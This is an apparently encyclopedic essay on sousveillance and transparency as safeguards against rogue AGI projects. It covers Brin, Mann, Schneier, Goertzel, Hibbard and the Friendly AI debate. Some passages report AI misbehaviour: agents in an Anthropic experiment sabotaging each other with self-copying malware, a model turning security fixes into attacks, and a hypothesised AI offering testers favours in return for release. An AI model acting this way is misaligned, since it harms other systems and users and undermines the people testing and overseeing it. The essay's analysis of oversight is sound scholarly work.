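# Sousveillance and radical transparency as safeguards against rogue AGI projects

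## Sousveillance, the transparent society and the fear of a secret AGI project

Between about 1998 and 2016, several futurists and AI developers argued that the best protection against a dangerous AI project is to make such projects visible. If many people can see what developers are doing, they reasoned, someone will spot trouble while it can still be corrected. Their concern was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, or more. They opposed secret development and were nearly as suspicious of proposals for a small, careful elite to build AGI on everyone else's behalf. Others in the same circles wanted to keep the designs secret, since publishing a design also makes it available to reckless people. The advocates of visibility took their vocabulary from an earlier argument about cameras in streets and shops.

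### Watching from below

*Sousveillance* (Mann, Nolan and Wellman, 2003) defined surveillance as organisations observing people, and sousveillance as people recording and scrutinising those who hold power over them. The word comes from the French *sous* (below) and *veiller* (to watch).

Shops film their customers from dark domes on the ceiling, but tell customers who take out a camera that photography is not allowed. In 2001 Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto who invents wearable computers, went with his students into shops in a large Canadian city, wearing cameras, display screens and dark domes of their own. On earlier visits, with hidden cameras, they had asked staff what the ceiling domes were for. One answer was that they were temperature sensors, and a record-store owner said they were light fixtures. Staff objected most in places that had the most cameras, such as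 casinos and jewellers. They mostly gave way once the wearer claimed to have no control over the camera, or complained loudly into a headset to a remote "boss" who supposedly required the pictures. Mann and colleagues took this to mean that staff objected more to the challenge to the shop's authority than to the pictures. The visits show that shops film customers but object to being filmed. They are weak evidence about how institutions in general respond to scrutiny from below, because they were street theatre meant to provoke a reaction and had no control group.

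Mann and colleagues also used the word coveillance for watching between equals, which fits rival laboratories that monitor one another. Mann (2012), in *McVeillance*, added that a person can favour both surveillance and sousveillance, since the numbers of cameras pointing down and up can vary independently. But he thought oversight alone had a structural flaw. Street cameras make pickpocketing harder but do nothing about the officers who run them, so the opportunity for crime moves up to the police. A committee to oversee the police moves it up again, to the committee's members. Mann argued this by analogy with supply and demand and left measuring the effect to later research. The worry applies with some force to AGI, because any body that supervises a secret project is likely to be small and to work out of public sight itself.

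### A tale of two cities

The science-fiction novelist David Brin had come to a similar view by another route in his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*. Its opening chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes two near-future cities where street crime has almost vanished and tiny cameras look down from every lamp post. In one city, the cameras report to police headquarters, where officers scan the pictures for offences, or perhaps for unwelcome opinions. In the other, any citizen can view any outdoor camera on a wristwatch television. A woman out late checks that nobody is waiting round the corner, and an officer arresting a teenage shoplifter follows procedure because strangers may be watching. The public can also look into police headquarters, including the room from which officers run the cameras, but not into people's homes.

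In Brin's transparent society, everyone can see everyone else, including the powerful. Brin admitted that he would find it hard to get used to living in either city, but he thought they were the only options. He argued that whatever legislators did, cameras would get smaller and cheaper, and the rich, the police and the technically skilled would have them. The only open question was who would get to look through them.

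Brin's story about cameras rests on an argument about error, which applies to AI better than anything about street crime does. He held that people have found only one partial cure for large mistakes, criticism, and that leaders hate to hear it. Rulers who could silence it went on to make terrible blunders, with nobody below able to object. In science, by contrast, a theory earns respect by surviving its critics' attempts to demolish it. *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, Brin's 2008 reply to the security writer Bruce Schneier, extended the point to markets and democracy, which in his view flourish in proportion to what buyers and voters know and fail when secrecy impedes them.

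Brin gave figures for the police-run city but only general evidence for the open one. His figures came from Britain, where police in King's Lynn installed sixty cameras and crime in or near the covered zones fell to a seventieth of its former level, and where Glasgow reported a 68 percent drop. Those cameras sent their footage to the police. For the open city, he cited the general record of science, free markets and an aggressive press, and observed that diners in a crowded restaurant seldom stare, partly because others would catch them at it. He said he was not claiming that candour always beats secrecy, only that the debate of the 1990s had neglected transparency.

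By 2016 Brin thought the open city was emerging in Estonia. The Estonian state holds health, income, insurance and benefit records in a single database. When an official opens a citizen's record, the citizen learns who opened it, and the official has to answer questions about why. Defence matters and imminent police investigations stay closed. Brin did not settle whether the arrangement would work outside a small, well-educated country.

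### Friendly AI and its doubters

A small network of AI researchers and transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to outgrow the limits of human biology, connected the topic of cameras to that of AI. In *Call for Book Chapters*, which sought proposals by February 2013, Goertzel and Goertzel wrote that humanity was "on the brink of the Singularity", the time when machines become more intelligent than people, though they acknowledged that nobody knew when or whether it would come. They asked contributors to consider whether surveillance technology would bring Big Brother or a "sousveillance" scenario in which everyone watches everyone, which they identified with Brin's transparent society.

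One of the two editors, Ben Goertzel, was trying to build AGI. He ran a company, Novamente, led an open-source project named OpenCog, and had founded a series of AGI conferences. His main opponents were at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But the institute and Novamente had jointly provided OpenCog's first funding in 2008, and Goertzel had for a time held the title of director of research at the institute. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, began the debate by listing points on which they agreed, including that humanity is on a risky course.

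The institute's central idea was Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that reliably acts for human benefit, ideally with proof. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) required this to hold even for systems far beyond human ability, so he ruled out safeguards that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. Such safeguards might work for a while but would then fail completely. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) used IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to explain what a guarantee might cover. Inspecting the program cannot show that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but it might show that the program searches for winning positions and not losing ones. They hoped for a similar guarantee about what an AI is trying to do, one that would still hold after the AI rewrote its own code.

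They set the bar so high because they expected AI to improve quickly once it reached about human level. The period in which AI goes from there to far beyond human level is called takeoff. A fast takeoff, which Goertzel calls a "hard takeoff", lasts hours to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Yudkowsky and colleagues started from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a machine able to improve its own intelligence becomes better at finding the next improvement. Returns would diminish as the system used up the easy improvements, and they conceded that the net rate of improvement is hard to estimate. They expected it to be high for two reasons. First, if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run many copies at high speed by the time the software arrives. Second, human intelligence is probably nowhere near a ceiling, because humans are only the first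 species able to produce a technological civilisation, and possibly the least intelligent that could. On this view, an AI able to do AI research might become superintelligent before researchers or policymakers had safety measures ready. Even without malice, it could kill people if it had a use for the energy and materials they depend on.

Goertzel set out his disagreement in an October 2010 essay on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that progress toward AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He accepted that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity, but he could not find a written argument that this was likely, so he reconstructed one and rejected most of its premises. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some system had obviously shown the general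 intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He also doubted that anyone could prove a design safe. A proof applies to real machines only through assumptions about physics, which scientists revise from time to time, and nobody knows how to turn the everyday notion of "safe" into a goal precise enough to prove anything about. The Singularity Institute's own 2010 paper is more guarded than Goertzel's version of the claim. It says that a wide range of AI designs could look safe at first and still cause extinction after an intelligence explosion.

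If only a design with assured friendliness is safe, people watching an unproven system cannot make it safer and can at most get the project stopped. If no such assurance is available, safety has to come partly from the people around the machine. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) took this second view in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They gave up on guarantees and looked for ways to improve the odds, several of which relied on working in the open. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, complained that the Singularity Institute "discounts pre-singularity politics", meaning the human contest over AI before any superintelligence exists.

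### What makes a project rogue

A rogue AGI project is an effort to build AGI that is secret, malicious or careless enough to endanger others. Goertzel and Pitt worried that terrorists could copy an open-source AGI project and build something destructive from it. In the IEET essay, Goertzel was far more worried about nasty people misusing early AGI than about hard takeoffs.

The people running a careless project have no such intentions. They are in a hurry, or they have convinced themselves that the risks are small. Yudkowsky and colleagues feared an AI arms race in which the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win. Goertzel also listed people who would "hastily create a superhuman AGI" among the dangers he took seriously.

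Another worry is a project whose members mean well, and may even be competent, but answer to nobody. Goertzel and Pitt were sceptical of self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". In a later paper on open-source AI, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued that law and public opinion should treat AI designers as humanity's agents, with duties roughly like those an agent owes a client. He thought that even designers who accepted that role would face an intense temptation to corruption because the stakes are so high, and that preventing it would require transparency, including an open-source design.

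People disagreed about which projects were careless and which were unaccountable. After Goertzel blogged about his AGI work, commenters influenced by the institute told him that creating an AGI without a proof of friendliness was essentially equivalent to killing everybody. By their standard, OpenCog was careless, even though its code was open to all. Goertzel and Pitt's reasoning implies that a small group perfecting a supposedly proven design in private would be unaccountable.

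Visibility also serves a different purpose for each kind of builder. Malicious builders will hide, and exposing them helps only if someone has the power to stop them. Careless builders may already work entirely in public, but lack competent critics and the willingness to listen to them. When builders are well-meaning but unaccountable, outsiders need to see enough to test whether the good intentions are real and whether the work lives up to them.

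### What a project discloses, and to whom

Goertzel and Pitt contrasted a top-secret installation run by a select group with open development in the manner of Linux, the operating system that volunteers and companies build in public, and they asked whether anything meaningful lies between. Quite a lot does, because "open" runs together two separate questions. One is what a project discloses. The possibilities form a rough ladder:

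- its existence: that the work is under way, and who is doing it
- its purpose: what the builders intend to make, and for whose benefit
- its safety results: which dangers they have tested for, and what they found
- its methods: the theory, the system's architecture, the way they train it
- its code and weights, the weights being the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training. Anyone who has both can run and modify the system without the builders, and nobody can take the release back.

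A project must also choose whom to tell. It may confide in its peers, report to a regulator, admit vetted experts who promise confidentiality, or tell everyone. Five rungs and four audiences make twenty combinations, and a project can choose any mixture of them. In Mann's terms, reporting to a regulator serves oversight, exchanging information with rivals is coveillance, and only disclosure that reaches the people below is sousveillance. The ladder is rough because the rungs do not always come in order. For example, someone could post code and weights anonymously, which would disclose the top rung while concealing who built the system and why.

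The Singularity Institute shows how a project can be open about its existence and purpose but closed about its methods. It publicized its existence and purpose as much as it could, running annual Singularity Summits, inviting speakers who disagreed with it, and publishing its reasons for seeking Friendly AI. But its reasoning favored secrecy about methods. As Goertzel noted in the IEET essay, anyone who fully accepts the Scary Idea should not publish papers on the theory of how to build AGI, since a careless reader could use them. He believed that the institute was doing no practical AGI work at the time, but he could say only that his own work was closer to a provably friendly design than anything its researchers had made public.

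## The case for mutual watching between AGI builders and the public

The Singularity Institute could decide for itself which parts of its work to publish. The advocates of visibility wanted outsiders to have a say in such decisions, and their general argument for it runs in four steps:

1. Mistakes and abuses grow in secret, because nobody outside can object to them.
2. Rivals and ordinary citizens have reasons of their own to go looking for them.
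3. Cheap recording and communication make the looking possible.
4. People who know that others can see them mostly correct themselves, and others can stop the ones who do not.

Most of the case for mutual watching comes from David Brin, who was thinking of society as a whole rather than AI laboratories. He calls the arrangement reciprocal accountability, in which rivals and citizens check one another, as they do in markets, science, courts and elections. He thinks Western societies have lived this way, imperfectly, for about two hundred years. On that view, an AGI project would normally be open and would have to justify any secrecy.

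### From seeing to correcting

Brin quotes the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who held that "in secrecy error undetected will flourish and subvert". Yet the secret laboratory Oppenheimer directed built a working atomic bomb. Its physicists could check one another's calculations, but outsiders could not question whether to build the bomb or what to do with it. The same may well be true of an AGI project. A good team will catch many of its own technical errors, but it has much less reason to catch the error of imposing too much risk on everybody else.

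Brin relies on rivalry among elites, rather than public spirit, to make people look: unions watch management, tort lawyers watch large corporations, and regulators watch moguls. For AGI, the obvious pair is two competing laboratories, which have the expertise to understand each other's work. But a laboratory that finds its rival skipping safety tests can either expose the rival or skip its own tests to keep up. In a race, skipping tests may be more advantageous, and accusing a rival also invites questions about the accuser's own conduct. Rivalry therefore gives a laboratory less motive to expose problems than it gives a tort lawyer facing a chemical company. The argument depends on watchers who gain from exposing a problem and lose nothing if the project slows down, such as journalists and campaign groups.

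The best example of what cheap recording can do comes from Bruce Schneier, a critic of Brin. In 2005 police arrested seventeen-year-old Erik Crespo over a shooting in a New York elevator, and he secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective later denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective was indicted for perjury. Nobody doubted that Crespo was the gunman, since a surveillance camera had filmed the shooting. The case for mutual watching requires only that the recording held the detective to account, which it did.

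Crespo was in the room, but the public has no such access to an AGI project, and a camera at the fence would show only the outside of a building. The important evidence is in logs, test results and internal messages, and it gets out only if the company publishes it, a regulator demands it or an employee speaks up. Watching AGI builders therefore depends much less on cheap cameras than Brin's general argument suggests, and much more on disclosure rules and insiders.

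Exposure also does not always lead to lasting correction. In 2016 a reader asked Brin about a transfer of kidney patients' data that had also included HIV test results and details of abortions and drug overdoses. Brin (2016) answered that the public's knowledge of the transfer was itself an example of sousveillance. He also thought that if people protested and forced a retreat this year, the same protest would not work the next. Exposure can force a temporary retreat on his account, but I think a lasting correction requires someone with the power to impose it.

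Brin also uses the value of visibility to argue against a forced pause in AI research. In Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an excerpt from his 2026 book, he recalls that virtually all the major gene-splicing laboratories agreed in 1975 to stop for about six months while they worked out safety procedures. He thinks that this succeeded because the players were few, known, transparent and mature, and that none of these conditions holds for AI. He argues that a coerced pause would drive talented people into secret laboratories, much as American anti-communism drove the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen to China in the 1950s. He names no such AI laboratory, though he suspects Wall Street trading houses of funding the most dangerous secret work. But if the 1975 pause worked because the laboratories could see one another, the example supports making AI laboratories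 visible first and then considering a pause at least as much as it supports giving up on pauses.

### Where a society of watchers might settle

In 2011 Ben Goertzel interviewed Brin about sousveillance for *H+ Magazine*. In the extract reprinted as Futurismic's *David Brin talks sousveillance*, Brin described how he hoped a society of mutual watchers would behave. People would "zoom in" wherever others might be scheming, cheating or pursuing some harmful delusion. Otherwise they would look away out of self-interest, since snoops would get caught and people would want the neighbours they had left alone on their side when somebody else bothered them. Brin conceded that this goal might not be attainable, but said he had seen plenty of evidence that people were closer to it than their ancestors ever imagined.

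Goertzel agreed that this was one possible "attractor", a mathematical term for a state that a system drifts toward and then tends to stay in. He suggested two worse ones. Endless spying might become the culture, so that nobody had any privacy, or societies might stop at uneasy middle grounds where companies and other organisations impose mutual, overwhelming sousveillance on their own employees or members. He pointed out that existing technology had already led to different cultures in different places, so nobody should expect cameras to have the same result everywhere.

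Brin replied that the older attractors were the ones to fear. By his estimate, 99 percent of societies since the invention of farming had no freedom, because oligarchs controlled the flow of information. He wanted sousveillance mainly because he believed it would end that threat for good. He called it a very smart question whether the cure could be worse than the disease. In *Contemplating life*, Brin (2024) later conceded that transparency between equals can go badly, and cited China's "social credit" system as a case where a conformist majority can use it to bully dissidents and eccentrics. One reader of the Futurismic extract gave an older example, writing that most accusations in the European witch hunts came from neighbours, not from clergy or nobles.

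How much of this applies to AGI depends on how many people could build one. If it takes a large organisation, the public can watch a handful of companies without monitoring private life, and Goertzel's first bad outcome does not arise. His second could easily arise inside the companies. A laboratory might have its researchers record one another and call this transparency. In Steve Mann's terms it would be surveillance, because the recordings would go up to management. Researchers with doubts about a project would also be less likely to voice them in front of colleagues who were recording.

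Brin's hope also rests on people being able to recognise scheming when they see it. Diners can tell when somebody at the next table is eavesdropping. Very few people can tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one, so a curious public might well zoom in on the wrong thing, such as a chatbot's rude remark. Some of the watchers have to be experts, which narrows the circle again. (Goertzel returned to the subject with Stephan Vladimir Bugaj in "Sousveillance and AGI", a chapter of *The End of the Beginning*, which Humanity+ Press published in 2015.)

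### The lone builder

If one person could build a dangerous AI at home, watching a few companies would not reveal it. In the Uehiro Centre's blog post *Enlightened surveillance?*, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute listed the possible benefits of universal surveillance. Most were everyday matters such as less crime, smaller armies and no more passwords. But he also thought it would lower the chance that a lone individual could cause a disaster with an engineered bacterium or a dangerous AI, and that it might be the only way of dealing with such threats.

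Armstrong gave this benefit the most weight in *Life in the fishbowl* (2013), an essay for the magazine *Aeon*. In the extract that Gizmodo reprinted, he described how surveillance would catch a pandemic in its first days, or catch somebody making the pathogen. Doctors could then go to exactly the right places, and the authorities could quarantine small areas instead of closing airports. He said he would never argue that the benefits outweigh the harms. He expected universal surveillance to come whether people liked it or not, and wanted them to demand something in return.

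Critics said he had not shown how anyone would obtain these benefits. He answered with a list of proposals on the blog Practical Ethics that brought him much closer to Brin's position, and Brin left an approving comment. He argued that people should not trust privacy laws, because the governments that spy on them would enforce those laws. Instead, they should find out who is using their data and for what, film police officers whenever they are on duty, put cameras in boardrooms, and let many private groups with different aims run their own cameras.

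Armstrong wrote that if the world tracked every gram of uranium, nobody would need to keep the plans of the atomic bomb secret, because nobody could build one unnoticed. He called this an extreme example, but it shows that surveillance could replace secrecy only when a project needs a scarce physical ingredient. The largest AI training runs do, because they use enormous numbers of specialised chips. The individual at home, whom Armstrong was worried about, may not. Somebody growing bacteria also has to obtain cultures and equipment, whereas somebody writing a dangerous program looks like anybody else at a keyboard. To catch that person, the watchers would have to read every screen and understand what was on it. AI is therefore the harder of Armstrong's two cases, and he did not explain how surveillance would handle it.

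Two commenters on his first post raised further doubts. One reported that researchers have studied street cameras more than any other kind of surveillance and found them not especially effective against crime. The other argued that villages, where everybody has always watched everybody, are full of prejudice and abuse of minorities, because watching tends to amplify existing power relations. Armstrong answered that villagers care what their neighbours do and city people mostly do not, and that greater visibility seems to have made people more tolerant of homosexuality. But he admitted that nobody knows how a large and diverse society would adjust.

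### Unequal partners

The best-known objection to Brin also rests on the idea that watching multiplies existing power. In *Privacy and Power* (2008), Schneier thought that what he called the mutual disclosure argument fails whenever the two sides start out unequal. The argument holds that if you and I know all about each other, neither of us can use that knowledge against the other. But a police officer who learns your name can search databases, open a record on you or put you on a watch list, while you can do almost nothing with the officer's name.

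Schneier suggested thinking of existing power as the exponent in an equation that gives the value of new information. He gave no numbers, but suppose, for illustration, that a piece of information has a size of 2, the citizen has a power of 1 and the agency has a power of 5. The information is then worth 2 to the citizen (2¹) and 32 to the agency (2⁵), so a seemingly fair exchange of one such piece each puts the agency 30 further ahead. Schneier concluded that forcing openness on government is generally good and forcing it on laypeople is generally bad.

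Brin did not dispute that power multiplies the value of information, but he replied that it also multiplies the value of secrets, and that elites exploit their advantage most when nobody can see them doing it. He argued that citizens can make information more valuable to themselves by pooling their influence, since a campaign organisation can use information that would be worthless to any one of its members. He also objected to letting the public watch elites while barring elites from watching the public. Somebody would have to define who counts as a dangerous elite, and he expected elites to control the definition and exploit every exception. He asked for a single case in history in which elites had let themselves be blinded in this way.

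One of Schneier's readers, posting as Karellen, objected that in Brin's society citizens could look up every search the officer had ever run and check for a pattern of abuse. An anonymous reader replied that this works only if the officer keeps no private list on paper, and that a government trustworthy enough to be fully open could equally be trusted to respect privacy. Karellen answered that paper lists do not scale, and that technology is what makes the abuse dangerous. Perhaps most usefully for AI, a reader called NickM argued that mutual openness comes one system at a time, and that each step shifts power toward somebody before the next step can restore the balance.

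Schneier has the stronger argument about the terms of the exchange between a citizen and an AI company. When someone asks a chatbot about an illness or a quarrel at work, the company can store the conversation and combine it with millions of others. If the company handed over its training code in return, that person could do nothing with it. NickM's worry also applies, because the companies already receive the conversations, while anything they reveal about themselves comes later, if at all.

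But Schneier's conclusion also gives advocates of visible AGI most of what they want, and on better terms than Brin's, because they can demand openness from the powerful without exposing anyone's private life. They should still keep Brin's account of how disclosure becomes useful. Very few citizens can judge a laboratory's safety tests alone, but a university group or a well-funded campaign can, and can then tell everyone else what it finds.

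Brin's question about who defines the elite is still a good one. For AI, a legislature can at least use something measurable, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. Companies will lobby over the threshold, as Brin would predict. Any such threshold also misses the lone builder, whom only something like Armstrong's universal surveillance might catch. Schneier's objection is strongest against that kind of surveillance, because laypeople are the ones being watched.

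### AI systems that watch each other

Since 2023 Brin has applied reciprocal accountability to the AI systems themselves. *Wired* published his essay "Give Every AI a Soul—or Else" that year, and *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023) explained his reasoning. He believes that nearly everyone in the field imagines AI in one of three forms: a slave of the corporation that owns it, a blob that copies itself everywhere, or a single overlord like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. An AI in any of these forms faces no independent rivals with a reason to report what it does. He proposes a fourth form, in which the most powerful AIs are distinct individuals, each able to say "I am me".

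He prefers this to building ethical rules into the machines because he expects rules to fail. He wrote in 2024 that a superintelligent being bound by laws will turn into a lawyer and find a way around them, unless other lawyers can keep up and catch it. He thinks human regulators cannot keep up, so the other lawyers have to be AIs.

The scheme needs three incentives. The top AIs must have a reason to become and remain individuals, because rivalry is impossible among systems that a company or a government controls. They must gain something by exposing one another's faults, and Brin suggests rewarding them with memory, processor time or access to resources in the physical world. An AI that has grown large while behaving well should also earn the right to reproduce by splitting into smaller entities that can go on competing fairly. When a reader warned that this could become an arms race among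 AIs, and that competitive games need rules and referees, Brin agreed. He also expected some AIs to cheat, but answered that at some point "you must trust your children", who may see the advantages of fair competition for themselves.

Brin's *AIlien Minds*, published in March 2026, is the book-length version, and he revises it almost monthly because the subject moves so fast. Brin (2026), in *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is*, posted a summary of the book written by the AI model Claude and vouched for its accuracy. According to that summary, everything depends on AIs having lasting, traceable identities, because without them AIs cannot acquire reputations, and without reputations they cannot be held accountable. The book also proposes "disputation arenas", formal contests modelled on courtrooms, scientific peer review and markets, in which rival parties would test the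 claims and behaviour of AI systems. In an interview for Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), Brin called for a unique digital licence for every AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) and for "white hat" AIs to fight malicious ones on people's behalf.

Brin's main evidence is historical. Lawyers, businesses and scientists restrain each other, and he regards this as the only method that ever tamed human predators. But AIs, unlike human rivals, can copy themselves. If an operator can retire an agent with a bad record and start the same model under a new licence, the record means little. The incentives Brin proposes help somewhat, because the new agent would have none of the memory or processor time that its predecessor had earned. They do not help when the supposed rivals are near-copies of one model, with no reason to inform on each other.

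*AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion* (Brin, 2026) cites an Anthropic experiment as support. Researchers gave three of the company's Claude agents the same software project and incompatible instructions, without telling them about each other. The agents assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other with increasingly aggressive malware that copied itself. Anthropic remarked that such agents lack the norms, reputations and means of recourse that limit this behavior among people, and Brin added incentives and accountability to the list. The experiment shows that rivalry without rules can quickly lead to sabotage, but it did not test whether identities and rewards would have reduced the conflict. Brin also notes that agents will cooperate to attack a common target, and his scheme most needs to prevent AIs from cooperating against people.

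The proposal also requires a lot of the builders, since a company would have to give up control of its strongest system for that system to become a real rival to others. Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that an advanced AI needs an assurance of friendliness before it runs at all. Anyone who shares this view would see the proposal as releasing several unproven systems and hoping that they keep one another in check. Brin would answer that nobody will produce such an assurance and that no human institution has ever had one.

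Engineers are already discussing the more modest part of the plan, giving agents identities. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that it was a recurring theme at a San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify agents, and what this would mean for the people they act for. An agent that books a clinic appointment or moves money under a permanent identity leaves a trail back to a person. If the company that runs the agents can read that trail but its customers cannot read the company's own records, Brin's licences would increase the imbalance that Schneier described. The effect depends largely on whether the licence names only the AI and its developer, whom the public has reason to watch, or the user as well.

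## The case for building AGI in the open

Brin's scheme would let outsiders judge AI systems by their conduct while the builders kept the designs to themselves. Others, including Hibbard (2008) in *Open Source AI*, wanted outsiders to have the designs as well. Hibbard wanted AI to be open source, meaning that developers publish their code and let anyone read, change and reuse it. His three arguments concerned corruption, errors and politics.

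### Whom the design serves

Hibbard's view that AI designers are agents for all of humanity starts from the division of labour. People specialise, so they let experts make many decisions for them, as voters do with legislators and shareholders do with executives. Their main protection against self-serving experts is knowing what the experts decide and what they stand to gain.

By itself this supports less than Hibbard wanted. Shareholders see a company's accounts but not its trade secrets. He needed a reason why the clients should see the design itself, and his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) supplies one. It describes an AI that scores each possible outcome by adding up the values that different people would put on it:

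U = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the value that the first person puts on the outcome, u₂ is the second person's, and so on. The weights c₁ to cₙ add up to 1. If the weights are all equal, the AI serves everyone alike (Hibbard's preferred version also gives extra help to the least satisfied). A company could instead set each weight in proportion to the number of shares each person owns, and a dictator could set one weight to 1 and the rest to 0. All three systems might be equally pleasant to talk to, so anyone who wants to be sure whom the AI serves has to read the one line of the design that sets the weights.

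Today's AI systems have no such line. A large language model acquires its tendencies in training, and they are stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read like a formula. Publishing those numbers lets researchers experiment on the model, but not see directly whom it favours. Hibbard later accounted for this in *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent* (2023), which asked for training procedures and the goals and instructions that owners give their systems, as well as source code and design documents.

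### Many people looking for mistakes

The argument about errors began with a dispute between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Shane Legg. Legg had produced a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he only wanted to prove that the AI would keep its friendly intentions as it changed. Hibbard thought this reply failed because an AI's intentions have to exist in some physical machine, so a proof that they will last is also a proof about the physical world, the kind Legg had ruled out.

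This argument would probably also count against proving chip designs correct, which engineers do on the assumption that the physical chip behaves as designed. Such a proof rules out many mistakes, even though it cannot rule out a faulty chip. Hibbard himself wrote in 2014 that chip makers should use testing as well as proofs.

But his conclusion holds whoever was right. If nobody can prove an AI friendly, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws in the design. If somebody can, other people still have to check that the proof is correct, since proposed proofs often contain errors, and that the actual design meets the conditions the proof assumes. Proof-checking programs such as Lean can now do part of that work, but they cannot check whether a formal statement captures what people mean by "friendly". Goertzel raised that difficulty in 2010, and in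 a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he still said the bottleneck was describing the human world formally, since language models are already pretty good at proving. Many readers with different backgrounds could help a great deal with that description.

Hibbard's book also gives a reason to include outsiders among the people checking an AI. He proposed testing an AI inside a simulated world, then letting people use a kind of animated map to explore the futures it had tried to bring about. The simulation has to finish before anyone looks, because an AI that expected viewers during the run might offer them favours in return for help. Hibbard thought the testers were a risk even without an offer, because they would know that the AI could serve their private purposes if they let it out. He therefore wanted the test results made available to everyone.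 That is a smaller demand than open source, since a company can publish test results without releasing its code.

### Cooperation, and the evidence for it

Hibbard expected a strenuous public fight over AI. He thought an open design would set a cooperative tone by reassuring people that they, and experts they trusted, had a part in the decisions. He was puzzled by the Singularity Institute, whose long-time leader seemed to Hibbard to have expressed contempt for politics. Hibbard could not see who, other than governments, would impose the institute's strict constraints on everyone else.

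His evidence for the cooperative tone was his own experience. In 1989 he released Vis5D, a program for exploring weather simulations in three dimensions and over time, and by his account the first open-source system for 3-D visualisation. VisAD and Cave5D followed. None of his earlier fears came true, and his users' generosity kept surprising him. The mailing lists had some foolishness but never a flame war, while the community around a proprietary system in his department suffered from mistrust and technical problems.

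Hibbard called this anecdotal, but it does count against the worry that opening a project fills it with vandals. However, nobody can do much harm with a weather viewer, and rival states do not compete to own one, so his experience is weak evidence of how people behave when the software is worth billions or could be used as a weapon.

### Why he rejected the nuclear comparison

Hibbard granted that humanity has arguably benefited from keeping the details of nuclear and biological weapons secret, but he thought the reason does not carry over to AI. Weapons are useful only for killing and harming people. An elite that used them would destroy productive capacity and lose its own legitimacy, so it has a motive not to use them. An elite that used AI selfishly would lose no productive capacity and would gain power. It could also use AI to stop anyone else from developing AI, which is much less true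 of weapons.

This answers half of the objection. It shows why an AI secret is dangerous in the hands of the people who keep it, but governments also keep weapon designs secret to stop outsiders from using them, and in that respect the comparison between AI and weapons still holds. Hibbard also assumed that an elite with a superintelligent AI would not behave stupidly. This assumption rules out the accidents Yudkowsky feared, and it is hard to reconcile with Hibbard's own view that designers make mistakes that only many readers will catch.

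Hibbard admitted that open source may enable malicious and incompetent people to build harmful AI. He argued that benign and competent people must out-compete them, and that the benign people's AIs should then prevent the harmful ones. His remedy therefore relies on the same ability to stop everyone else that made a private elite so dangerous, but gives it to democratic governments under pressure from a broad public movement. He thought these governments controlled far greater resources than any other institution, and he counted on takeoff being slow enough to give them time.

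Hibbard's case for openness rests largely on how he ranked the dangers. In Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he said he worried more about an AI that knows the values of its rich and powerful masters and dominates everyone else for their benefit than about one that wipes people out because it cannot learn their values. Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute replied that a machine able to learn human values need not have any motive to follow them. Publishing designs increases the number of people who can start an unsafe AI, which matters most if Muehlhauser is right. But if Hibbard is right, the greater danger is that only a few people control an AI that works exactly as they intended, and secrecy helps them.

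### Linus's law and the trouble with closed groups

Goertzel and Pitt were building OpenCog in the open, so they had a stake in the question. They presented their view that the open approach is probably preferable as an intuition rather than a rigorous argument. It rested partly on their distrust of self-appointed elites and partly on Linus's law, a maxim of open-source programmers named after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." If enough people read a program, each fault will be obvious to somebody. Goertzel and Pitt thought a closed project would struggle to get the same level of criticism, and that outside theorists could not point to specific flaws in a design they had never seen. They added that even if a theory of friendliness is sound, a program based on it may not conform to it.

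Linus's law works well for faults that show up in ordinary use and that a later version can repair. But if an AI seems safe until it is powerful enough to do harm, people might discover the fault too late. The law also depends on the people who spot a fault wanting to fix it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that an AI model, GLM 5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

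Goertzel and Pitt's best argument is that closed groups may lose control of their work over time. Someone may subvert the leadership, an outside party may take the project by force, or a member may defect for power or money, or after a quarrel. They thought a group's confidence that it is immune to these risks should not be taken seriously. The case for a careful elite depends on the elite staying careful for years while it holds something that everybody else wants. An open project avoids most of these risks because it has no secret to steal, but it also makes the technology available to anyone who would have stolen it.

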